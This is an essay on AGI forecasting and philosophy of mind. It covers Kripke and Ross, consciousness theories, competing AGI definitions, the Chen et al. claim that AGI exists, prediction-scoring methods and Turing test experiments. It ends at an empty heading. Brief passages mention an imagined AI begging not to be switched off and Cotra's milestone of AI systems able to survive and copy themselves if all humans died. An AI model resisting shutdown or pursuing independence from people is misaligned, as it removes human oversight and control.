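The second step borrows an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. "Quus" is an operation that gives the same results as "plus" when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. A calculator that has only received numbers below 57 has behaved as a quus machine would. If you enter 68 + 57 and it shows 125, you have ruled out quus, but not an operation that departs from addition at some higher number, and there will always be numbers that nobody has tried. Ross held that neither an infinite series of physical instances nor the calculator's other physical properties would settle which operation it performs.

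Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, stresses that the argument is about concepts rather than sensations, which he, as an Aristotelian, considers bodily. Anyone can understand the difference between a figure with 1,000 sides and one with 1,002, even though nobody can picture them clearly enough to tell them apart. A dog can want its dinner without having any concepts. So Feser would not expect a machine to acquire rational thought just because it acquired feelings.

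The first step is open to doubt. A person has also done only a finite number of sums, and it isn't clear what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus all along. Ross thought it self-defeating to deny that people ever really add or reason validly, because anyone who argues for the denial relies on valid reasoning. Peter Dillard concluded in *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism* (2011) that Ross hadn't shown that thinking is immaterial, and Feser has replied that Dillard's objections fail.

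Even if Ross and Feser are right, the calculator still shows 125. They deny that there is a fact about what the calculator is doing, but they don't predict that it will give a wrong answer. Likewise, if a machine prints a proof, mathematicians can check it line by line, as they could with the geometry result that OpenAI announced in May 2026, and use it even if the machine wasn't really reasoning. The argument would limit machine performance only if immaterial thought also made people write down answers that no physical process could produce. Feser says that Ross's view is perfectly compatible with modern neuroscience, so he doesn't seem to be relying on any known gap in what brains can physically do.

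### Same behaviour, different experience

Some theories of consciousness imply that two systems could behave identically even though only one has experiences. The most developed is the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. On this theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another in a way that can't be reduced to what the parts do separately. Φ (phi) measures this integration.

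A small circuit whose units send signals back to one another can have a Φ above zero. An engineer could copy such a circuit's behaviour for any fixed number of steps by building a new set of units for each step and letting signals travel only forwards. The copy needs more parts, but it turns the same inputs into the same outputs. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes a pair of this kind from Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch, in which the forward-only system has a Φ of zero and so, according to the theory, experiences nothing.

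*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) goes further by comparing three systems, each made of three on/off units. The systems behave alike outwardly, and their internal states follow the same overall sequence. But each system matches its eight possible states to the settings of individual units in a different way, so the systems also differ in which units affect which. For that reason, the theory assigns them different experiences. The paper concludes that digital computers might in principle emulate every function that conscious humans perform, yet experience nothing, or nothing much like what we experience.

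Tononi and Koch, in *Consciousness* (2014), applied this to a computer that simulates a human brain down to its synapses. They compared it to a computer simulation of a giant star, which doesn't bend space-time around the machine. The analogy is persuasive only if experience is like gravity. If experience is more like arithmetic, a simulated brain would have it, just as a simulated calculator really does add. But the outputs that interest a forecaster are clearly like arithmetic, since a simulated scientist's report contains the same words as a real scientist's.

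The claimed difference in experience follows from the theory's definition of consciousness, which a functionalist would reject. Nobody has measured the experiences of three-unit circuits, so these results aren't experimental evidence that capability can exist without experience. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) acknowledges a continuing dispute about whether anyone can test theories of this kind. It argues that more sophisticated AI won't resolve the dispute, which depends on how well each theory explains human consciousness. The circuits do show that one can deny experience to computers on principled, detailed grounds and still expect them to do everything we do.

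Some defenders of the view that only living things can have minds now make the same concession. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, imagine an AI that perfectly mimics human emotion and begs not to be switched off. If there were only enough power to save either the AI or a silent premature baby, they would choose the baby, because they hold that only a living, self-maintaining body can have experiences. The example works only if the AI's performance is flawless.

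### Theories that give consciousness a job

According to other theories, consciousness does something useful. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory, which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and others later developed. On this theory, the mind brings information together in a shared workspace and broadcasts it to its various parts. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) briefly describes the theory. If you smell gas while cooking, for example, you can turn off the hob, warn your family, remember a recent repair and decide to ring the engineer. These responses draw on different abilities, but all need the same piece of information.

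The ability to combine what one knows in an unfamiliar situation sounds very much like general intelligence. So if the workspace theory is right, AGI may need something like a workspace, and experience might not be optional. But the theory describes the workspace by what it does, and engineers can build a system that gathers information and broadcasts it. If consciousness is nothing more than that, they can build it into a machine that needs it. If experience is something further, a machine can have the useful broadcasting without it.

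Researchers have begun to try such mechanisms in artificial systems. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) discusses work on attention schema theory, which says that awareness is the brain's simplified model of its own attention. Giving an artificial system a model of its attention clearly improved how well it controlled that attention. The paper treats this as support for the theory's claim about the function of awareness, and doesn't infer that the system was conscious. The result is mildly encouraging for forecasters because it suggests that engineers can copy some of the benefits of consciousness without first settling what it is.

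### When the reply would fail

The forecasters' reply would fail if some task that AGI must perform requires experience, and machines cannot have experience. Both conditions have to hold:

| | Machines can have experience | Machines cannot have experience |
|---|---|---|
| **Some required task needs experience** | AGI is possible, and would be conscious | AGI is impossible |
| **No required task needs experience** | AGI is possible, and might be conscious | AGI is possible, and would not be conscious |

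Integrated information theory supports the claim that ordinary digital computers lack experience, but it also implies that they could emulate our functions without it. Workspace theories come closer to supporting the claim that capability requires experience, but they give little reason to think that machines can't have it. A critic can't simply combine the two claims, because the theories behind them disagree about what consciousness is.

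*If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence isn't conscious* (2023) comes closer to connecting them. Suppose a theory predicts how a system will change over time without taking consciousness into account. The paper calls consciousness dynamically relevant if a conscious system's actual history always differs from the theory's prediction. But a computer that is working properly does exactly what its computational description predicts. If consciousness is dynamically relevant, a conscious computer's history would have to both match that prediction and depart from it, so the computer isn't conscious.

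A workspace theorist can reject the definition because she thinks consciousness has its effects through ordinary brain processes, which a complete T would already include. Even if we accept the theorem, it establishes only that consciousness affects conscious systems and that computers lack it. It leaves open whether a computer could get the same results by other means. For example, a trained habit of checking might have the same effect as caring.

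So the critic needs to identify an ability that requires experience. This is hardest to defend for tasks that machines already perform, because either the task doesn't require experience or the machines have some. She will do better with abilities that machines still lack, such as running a shop well for a year, but she would have to explain why machines need experience for this rather than, for example, better training or a better memory.

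## What do forecasters' definitions of AGI leave out?

If a critic identified an ability that only a living or conscious being could have, AI's lack of it would delay AGI only under definitions that require that ability. None of the main definitions forecasters use requires conscious experience. They differ on whether AGI must be able to do physical work and whether it must have agency, the capacity to pursue goals without constant direction.

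Early uses of the term "AGI" covered more of the mind than forecasters' definitions do. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, quote a 2007 book that described AGI systems as having "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control". Forecasters have mostly dropped self-understanding, probably because nobody knows how to test for it from the outside.

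### Tasks and occupations

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) reports that the researchers together gave this a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The definition requires good robots, because "every task" includes physical work such as unblocking sinks. The survey also asked about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The researchers gave that a 50% chance by 2116.

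This gap of 69 years is hard to justify. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Slow adoption by employers can't explain the gap, because both questions were about what machines could do, not whether anyone would use them. The researchers probably gave different dates partly because "task" made them think of short, well-defined problems like the ones in their own work, while "occupation" made them think of a nurse's whole day. Dreyfus might have said it was better to think of the whole day, because a nurse also has to notice which tasks need doing.

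The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs panels of experts and practised forecasters, also defines AGI by occupations but excludes most physical ones. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Such occupations can still include some physical work. A head teacher, for example, may have to break up a fight in the corridor. The institute's question about whether AGI will arrive this century also depends on whether most of the panel will agree that it exists, so a panellist with a status objection could vote against a system that meets the written standard.

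OpenAI's definition requires less breadth and is more explicit about agency. Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter that Ajeya Cotra edits, quotes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When the commentator Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 more or less met this definition, Cotra disagreed, partly because the model couldn't yet run a profitable vending machine.

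### A video game and a model car

Metaculus has two questions about AGI, both built from tests. The older one opened in 2020 as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. A single system had to:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots;
- score at least 90% on questions that test common sense by asking what an ambiguous pronoun refers to;
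- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, after seeing fewer than ten SAT exams in training;
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

Two of these tests restrict how a system learned, although forecasters often say that they care only about what it can do. A language model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, in which case it fails the third test even with a perfect score. The question also requires the system to be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem. Its author explained that he only wanted to exclude a bundle of specialised programs, although the requirement sounds like a test of self-knowledge.

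Metaculus now lists the question under a more modest title, as Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). People once quoted its forecast as a date for AGI. It is now presented as a forecast for something weaker, though its tests are much the same.

The newer question, which Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces, asks about the first "general" AI system. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges ask difficult questions and try to unmask it. It must also answer exam questions in many subjects with 90% accuracy, solve programming problems and, given suitable robotic hardware and written instructions, assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari by itself. A system that could do all of the world's office work would therefore not count until it had also assembled the model. The assembly requirement makes the date depend on progress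 in robotics, but it wouldn't satisfy an enactivist, since the robot has no life to maintain.

In October 2025 the median dates were October 2027 for the weakly general system and June 2033 for the general one. By July 2026 they were August 2028 and October 2032. We can't tell how much of the gap between the two systems is due to the car requirement, because the Turing tests also differ.

We also can't tell how many forecasters had the exact criteria in mind. A capable model could fail the harder Turing test because it types too fast, or because it politely refuses a request that a person would laugh at. Developers have little reason to train away these habits just to settle a Metaculus question. So the criteria, read literally, could stay unmet long after most people agreed that AGI had arrived.

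Some forecasters deliberately answer a looser question. Samotsvety (2023), a group known for its forecasting record, defined AGI as a system that can pass a hard Turing test against a person in the top 5% who has access to experts. The group told its forecasters to follow the spirit of the definition rather than the letter. That avoids disputes about details like typing speed, but each forecaster's view of intelligence may then influence what they take the spirit to be.

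People also doubt that the criteria are demanding enough. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders using play money gave a 76% chance that the criteria are too weak. Only a handful of people traded, and the market's creator will settle it by whether he feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI. The figure is therefore not much use as a forecast, but it shows that traders don't equate AGI with meeting the criteria.

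### Lists of abilities

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) instead ranks systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks. It placed the best language models of 2023 on the first level, "Emerging AGI". The ranking is based on what a system can do, not the processes behind it, so it doesn't require consciousness, as the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out. Under this framework, physical ability makes a system more general but isn't necessary for AGI.

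*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) objects that *Levels of AGI* never explains why it leaves out physical tasks, and that putting the mental above the physical is a value judgement. The objection is fair. Ease of testing can't be the reason, because it is easier to check whether a robot has built a model car than whether a program has written a good poem. But *Levels of AGI* does allow that a system might need a body to gain the knowledge of the world that some cognitive tasks require. If this developmental claim about bodies is true, AGI could still have to wait for robots, even under a definition without physical tasks.

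DeepMind's approach has since changed. A 2026 paper by Burnell and colleagues, which shares three authors with *Levels of AGI*, divides intelligence into ten faculties such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. One faculty, "generation", includes the ability to control a body or a robot's moving parts. The paper leaves out touch and smell for now, because their importance for intelligent behaviour is unclear. It compares each system with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, but it doesn't specify how to combine scores within a faculty. A system that writes beautifully but can't move might therefore pass or fail on "generation", depending on how its scores are combined.

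Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores rise and fall together across people. Ten abilities count for ten points each, and a system needs all 100 to be an AGI. They gave GPT-4 and GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, these scores:

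| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

It would be a mistake to forecast AGI by extending a straight line through the two totals, which would reach 100 around the start of 2029. Most of the gain came from mathematics, reasoning and hearing, and GPT-5 had little left to gain in mathematics. It had made no progress on storing memories, so the date of AGI under this definition could depend almost entirely on when somebody solves that problem.

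The theory covers more than these ten abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad ones, including smell, touch, the sense of one's own movement and physical coordination. Hendrycks and his co-authors left out touch and motor skills because they wanted to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". An enactivist will object that this assumes the mind is separate from the body's equipment, which is the point in dispute. Even so, some of the tests involve physical action. One question asks which path a zip should follow to close a suitcase, and another test measures how fast and accurately a system can move a pointer.

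Hendrycks had taken a different view seven months earlier in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he co-wrote. It called AGI a vague and not very useful goalpost, partly because a dangerous system might not qualify if it couldn't fold clothes or drive. His later definition doesn't require the ability to fold clothes.

The definitions compare as follows:

| Definition | Physical work | Agency |
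|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | Included | Must work unaided |
| Metaculus, weakly general | None | Must learn and play a game |
| Metaculus, first general | One assembly task | Must follow instructions by itself |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Only within mainly non-physical jobs | Whatever the jobs require |
| OpenAI | Whatever "most" valuable work includes | "Highly autonomous" |
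| Morris and colleagues | Optional | A separate scale |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Excluded | Must plan, but needn't choose its own goals |

*Physical AI* (2026) treats "physical AGI" as a separate goal. Such a system would have to act well across different tasks, surroundings and robot bodies, and acquire abilities it lacked without anyone redesigning it. Forecasters could then give separate dates for cognitive and physical work, and critics could say which date they dispute.

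### Has AGI already arrived?

Under a loose enough definition, AGI already exists. In a February 2026 *Nature* article, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued that current language models are AGI. They start from the usual informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can, and reject requirements that no individual person meets, such as never making mistakes or being an expert in everything.

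Erika Johnson, writing for the university, describes the three tiers of evidence for general intelligence that Chen and his co-authors use. A system on the first tier can read, write and hold an adequate conversation. A system on the second wins gold medals at olympiads and solves doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which hardly any people make. Chen and his co-authors think that the best models have reached the second tier, and that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

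Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes replies to the objections, along with responses from philosophers. The reply on embodiment is that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his intelligence. But Hawking learned about the world as a child with a working body, so his case shows that a person can remain intelligent after losing most movement. It doesn't show whether a mind could develop without any. Will Conner, one of the philosophers, added that the critics' point is that general intelligence involves adapting to feedback from one's surroundings, not that flesh is special.

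Another respondent, Daniel Story, objects that the definition shifts, and he seems to be right. Chen and his co-authors define AGI by the tasks people can do, but they accuse critics who mention tasks involving movement of anthropocentric bias. They could avoid the problem by excluding motor tasks from the start, as Hendrycks did, but that choice wouldn't show that bodies are irrelevant.

On agency, they admit that language models usually act only when a user gives them a task. They compare the models to the oracle at Delphi, which they would count as intelligent if it answered every question accurately, even if it never spoke first. That may be enough for intelligence, but their definition requires almost all cognitive tasks, and many of these include noticing that something needs doing. A shopkeeper with the oracle's help would still have to notice that the freezer sounded odd before asking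 about it. This part of their case is open to a performance objection, which newer agents that do more without prompting may answer better than the oracle comparison does.

On understanding, Chen and his co-authors hold that a model of the world requires only the ability to predict what would happen if things were different. The philosopher Ali Hasan remarked that this conflicts with Searle's argument without addressing it. The man in the Chinese room could answer questions about what would have happened if the hamburger had been good and still not know what the questions meant. Chalmers also defined intelligence by outputs, but he said he was setting the question of mind aside. Chen and his co-authors can't set it aside so easily, because they want to draw the larger conclusion that "we are no longer alone in the space of general intelligence".

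### Two black boxes

Several critics objected to the comparison with people itself. Chen and his co-authors argue that we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines the same way. Vannacci (2026), a researcher at the University of Florence, calls this symmetry "fictitious" in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*. We don't fully know how human minds produce behaviour, and we have no rival explanation that leaves intelligence out. Vannacci says we do have such an explanation for language models, because engineers built them to predict text and we know how that works. He thinks treating people and models as two similar black boxes assumes that similar outputs have similar explanations, which is the point in dispute.

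He is right that the comparison needs an argument, but no computer could meet his own standard, even though he says that AGI is possible in principle. He says that establishing it would require evidence that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour, and the mechanism of a working computer always accounts for what it does. If neuroscientists fully explained how the brain works, the same standard would give us a reason to doubt that people are intelligent. Knowing that engineers trained a network to predict text also does little to explain how it solves a particular geometry problem. Leon Bergen, one of the four authors, says that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

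The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a better version of the point on Daily Nous. We normally recognise fruit in a shop at a glance, but a glance wouldn't be enough if we knew that people had spent years making convincing imitations. Likewise, he argued, we should use everything we know about where a system came from, and it isn't bias to treat a machine's answer differently from a person's. This can matter to a forecaster too. If a model has practised on thousands of similar exam questions, its high score is weaker evidence of how it will handle an unfamiliar job than the same score would be for a student who hadn't.

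In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (*Tech Policy Press*), Salvaggio (2026) accused Chen and his co-authors of circular reasoning. Engineers design language models to produce text that looks thoughtful, he argued, so we can't treat that appearance as evidence of thought. He blames functionalism, which he takes to be the view that whatever consistently behaves as if it were intelligent is intelligent. That view is closer to behaviourism, because functionalists also care about the internal states that produce the behaviour.

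The charge of circularity is fair when the test is whether a conversation seems human, but much weaker when something outside the conversation decides the result. A driving school also trains its pupils for the driving test, and most of those who pass can drive. Salvaggio largely accepts this for programming, where he says a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell from one that codes. He thinks the difference matters for work such as consoling a lonely person, where words that nobody means fail to do the job. He also denies that calling a system unintelligent means calling it useless, so apart from a few kinds of work, his objection is about whether a system counts as intelligent rather than what it can do.

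Chen and his co-authors could be right by their own definition, and Metaculus forecasters could also be right to expect a general AI system in the 2030s, because the two use different thresholds. The Metaculus threshold includes assembling a model Ferrari, so the argument that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence is no reason to change that forecast.

### Does the term mean anything?

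Chen and his co-authors assume that people have general intelligence, and briefly set aside the view that even people lack it as too remote from most discussion of AI. But the concept objection is serious. In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, Mitchell (2024) reports that AI researchers disagree about whether the term "means anything coherent at all", even as companies and governments make large decisions based on it. She adds that many people who build AI think of intelligence very differently from those who study it in humans and animals.

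One reason to doubt definitions based on tasks is that nobody can complete the list of abilities. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) points out that a large enough collection of narrow skills could come close to satisfying such a definition without having whatever it was meant to capture. Another reason is that GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, which was normal for a language model but in a person would mean severe amnesia. Psychologists speak of general intelligence because people who are strong in one mental ability tend to be strong in others, and that pattern may not exist in machines.

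Aguilera Briones applied several kinds of definition to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, and got different verdicts. The claim held under a definition based on task performance, but not under definitions based on psychological testing, a scheme of capability levels, or how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under an economic definition, the claim couldn't be judged without evidence that the systems were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, and the evidence was from 2024 and 2025, so a newer system might get different verdicts. But further progress won't necessarily bring agreement, because the definitions measure different things.

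*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that a single grand goal makes it harder to discuss what research is for and who should decide, and that the field should pursue several specific goals instead. This is advice about what to aim for, so a forecaster could agree with all of it and still estimate when companies that pursue AGI anyway will build it.

The usual reply to the concept objection is that anyone can forecast a date for a clear criterion, whatever we call it. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends watching three dangerous capabilities: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and AI research without human help. Cotra, who tries to avoid the term AGI, proposes a "self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems and machines that could keep running and copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. In January 2026 she thought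 this might happen within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

Cotra's milestone is more physical than any of the definitions in the table, because the systems would need robots to mine quartz, make chips and repair power stations. She compares this constant repair with what our own bodies do, and it closely resembles the enactivists' description of life. But she chose the milestone because AI systems could not kill everyone and survive without reaching it. An enactivist might still deny that such a population of AI systems was alive, but would find it harder to say that nothing was at stake for it.

 

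A clear criterion is enough for a date, but it has a cost when someone uses that date to draw a wider conclusion. Suppose an employer wants to know whether machines could replace most office workers by 2032, and takes the Metaculus median as her answer. Let C be the event that a system has met the criteria by then, and E the event she cares about. Then:

P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C) + P(not C) × P(E | not C)

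Suppose she gives C a probability of 50%. She might think that a system that met the criteria would have a 40% chance of being able to do the office work, since the tests are all short and a job lasts for years. She might also think that if no system had met the criteria, perhaps because none could build the car, there would still be a 10% chance that machines could do the work. With these invented numbers, the probability that machines can do the office work is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 25%, half of what she would get by treating the two events as the same.

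The concept objection applies to the 40%. If a person passed all of Metaculus's tests, we could be fairly confident she could learn an office job, because we know how abilities go together in people. For a machine we would need separate evidence, such as a record of doing long, messy work. A critic who thinks machines lack care or agency can accept the forecast for C and still argue that the 40% should be lower.

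Conclusions about minds need even more. Salvaggio worries that when the public hears that AGI has arrived, people will imagine a machine that knows what it knows and trust it accordingly. None of the definitions in the table tests for that. If a hospital let a system that met one of them make decisions alone because it supposedly understood the patients, the hospital would be relying on a claim that the forecasters deliberately left out.

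## How is a claim about the mind turned into a prediction?

Philosophers who argue that computers can't think seldom say what a forecaster should expect to see if they are right. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, proposed a way to work this out. They count as a prediction any statement about future AI that events could prove wrong. That includes claims that something is impossible, because anyone who believes such a claim should expect never to see a counterexample.

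Put in order, their method is roughly this:

1. State the claim.
2. Look for assumptions that the argument needs but its author didn't mention, and may not have noticed.
3. Find the most reasonable version of the claim that events could prove wrong.
4. Compare that version with what happened or, if it is too early, judge how far to trust its source.

The third step is easy to abuse. In his handbook on winning arguments, Schopenhauer recommends stretching an opponent's claim until it is easy to attack and narrowing your own until it is easy to defend. Armstrong and colleagues warn against both. They also accept that a philosopher may disown the prediction, since it often comes from the intuition behind an argument rather than the argument itself. A failed prediction therefore may not refute the argument.

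### Lucas and the sentence a machine can't prove

Their shortest example is J. R. Lucas's argument of 1961, which relies on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. Take any consistent formal system S that includes basic arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G such that:

G is true if and only if S contains no proof of G

Lucas's argument starts with a formal system S that proves only true statements, and a sentence G that means "S can't prove G." If S proved G, G would be false, so S can't prove G, and G is therefore true. Lucas argued that a person can see this, whereas a machine, which he took to be a formal system, can't prove its own G. He concluded that no machine could equal a human mind.

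According to Armstrong and colleagues, the hidden assumption is that a real program on a real computer behaves more like an ideal reasoner, who instantly proves everything provable, than like a person. People get by with inconsistent beliefs, and they have blind spots too. As an example, the philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", which everyone except Lucas can consistently assert.

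Lucas's conclusion sets no limit on what a machine can do, so nobody can test it directly. Armstrong and his co-authors extract from it only the prediction that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AI. This is much weaker than "AI is impossible", and it is hard to score because it leaves open how big the problem will be and where it will show up. An AI system that can't prove one peculiar sentence about itself could still do a lawyer's job. To make a prediction that a forecaster could use, a follower of Lucas would have to name a task, perhaps checking a program that contains a copy of the checker, and say that people will go on doing it better than machines.

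### Dreyfus in 1965

Hubert Dreyfus is a better subject because he said a good deal about actual machines. In "Alchemy and AI", a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, he described a pattern in which early success led to grand claims, followed by unexpected difficulties and then disappointment. He expected the optimism of 1965 to end in disappointment too, and it did. He also said that computers would struggle with ambiguous language, and that people use context in ways programs didn't and recognise objects largely by unconscious processes. Armstrong and colleagues call these predictions astoundingly prescient and say he was often right for the right reasons.

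Dreyfus thought that even decent chess computers were a long way off. In 1967 a program called Mac Hack beat Dreyfus, an amateur player. Another thirty years passed before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. So Dreyfus was wrong about decent chess, but right that computers would not beat the best players for some time.

He was most wrong in his conclusions. He wrote that "the boundary may be near" for computers, that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run we would have to think of non-digital machines. By 2014 digital computers could beat everyone at chess, translate most passages understandably and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which is full of wordplay. Language models, which also run on digital computers, now handle ambiguous language much better than any of those systems did.

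We can therefore draw two predictions from the same paper. The first, that the methods of 1965 would stall, was correct. The second, that digital computers would stall, was wrong because researchers found methods that Dreyfus hadn't foreseen.

How much credit Dreyfus deserves for the first is debatable, because somebody who answered "no" to every hopeful question about AI between 1960 and 1990 would have had an excellent record without knowing anything. But Dreyfus also described the difficulties that researchers ran into. He later said that he had never claimed AI was impossible. Armstrong and colleagues ignore this and score what he wrote in 1965, which seems right, because otherwise any predictor could improve their record afterwards.

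### Searle's two teams

Searle is harder to score, since his Chinese room argument grants the machine a perfect performance. Armstrong and colleagues turn to the intuitions around it and extract three predictions:

| Prediction | Verdict in 2014 |
|---|---|
| Philosophical progress on the gap between manipulating symbols and understanding them may help people design better AI | Correct |
| Researchers who credit simple symbol-manipulating programs with understanding won't succeed by that approach | Correct |
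| Other things being equal, a project using brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies the mind's functions | Too early to judge |

The second verdict is sound. SHRDLU, a program from around 1970, could respond sensibly to a request to pick up a big red block, but only in its small world of blocks. Giving its symbols names like "red" and "block" didn't help it outside that world, and researchers eventually gave up on building general intelligence that way.

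The first verdict is too generous, because a prediction that something "may help" can hardly fail. The evidence given is that the field moved away from symbolic programs, but it could have done so without help from philosophy, because networks trained on data worked better.

For the third, they imagine two teams racing to build a machine that passes the Turing test. One team programs an ordinary computer, while the other builds with brain tissue or something like it. If only the second machine can really understand, and understanding is hard to fake, the second team should win.

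Language models have now passed a version of the test, but which team won depends on what counts as brain-like. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, describe the models as "connectionist systems", meaning networks of simple units whose connections change in training. Each unit adds up weighted signals, roughly as a neuron does. If that is enough, the brain-like team won. But Jobst Landgrebe told Dormehl (2022), in *Why AI will never rule the world*, that the name "neural network" is "a complete misnomer", because even the most sophisticated ones have nothing to do with how the brain works.

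Searle would have agreed with Landgrebe that a network running on ordinary chips is just another program, and on that view the first team won. In 1980 he considered a program that simulated every nerve signal in a Chinese speaker's brain. He said it still wouldn't understand Chinese, because it copied the pattern of the signals but not the brain's power to produce understanding.

By Searle's standard, the prediction has failed so far. But this is weak evidence against his intuition, because other things were far from equal. Companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on digital computing, and nobody has spent anything comparable on machines made of brain tissue. The result is stronger evidence against the assumption that Armstrong and his co-authors had to add, that understanding is hard to fake. If Searle is right that language models understand nothing, faking understanding turned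 out to be easier than building a machine that understands.

### Can a computer hold a conversation?

Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who argue that nobody can model a system as complex as the brain, have made bolder predictions. *There is no general AI* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019) is subtitled "Why Turing machines cannot pass the Turing test". In September 2022 Landgrebe told Dormehl that when customers asked him to build chatbots, he had answered that "they won't work". OpenAI released ChatGPT about two months later. His answer was wrong as a prediction about useful products. Experiments have now tested the separate question of whether a computer can pass for a person.

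Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists then both at the University of California San Diego, first reported the main experiment in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). An interrogator had two chats open side by side, one with a person and one with an AI system, and had up to five minutes to decide which was the person. The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited online. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the person being questioned, and the analysis covered 1,023 games. Some models received only some background about the game and brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

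The peer-reviewed version added a 15-minute test with 205 new participants. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 took its place. The figures show how often interrogators chose the machine as the human:

| System | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | – |
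| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA (1960s chatbot) | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

Interrogators who couldn't tell the difference would choose the machine half the time. Interrogators in the study chose GPT-4.5 significantly more often than that when it used a persona, so it seemed more human than the people it was competing with. They were right 27% of the time with the persona and 64% without it. Turing had forecast that interrogators would be right at most 70% of the time, and this came true about 25 years late.

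The result has several limits. The interrogators were not experts and got no bonus for being right. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had imagined, in only 12%. Even ELIZA fooled people in nearly a quarter of the five-minute games, sometimes because it seemed too rude to be an AI. The models also had to be told what sort of person to imitate. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. He and Jones now see the test as measuring humanlikeness more than intelligence.

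Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, also argued that participants may have got confused or drawn the wrong lesson from the previous round, since everybody played both interrogator and witness and met a different machine each time. They added that no machine should score above 50% in a properly run test. Jones and Bergen have a good answer to this second point, which is that people also differ in how human they seem to strangers, so one person might beat another most of the time. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play a shy 19-year-old.

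Rahimov and his co-authors ran a stricter test, in which both people earned a bonus if the interrogator was right. Their machine also had instructions to act human. Interrogators identified it in 22 of 31 five-minute games, compared with 18 of 41 when they had one two-minute chat and no bonus. The test shows that conditions affect the results, but it is weak evidence about the best systems because the model had only about a billion parameters, against 405 billion for the larger LLaMa.

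### What would settle it?

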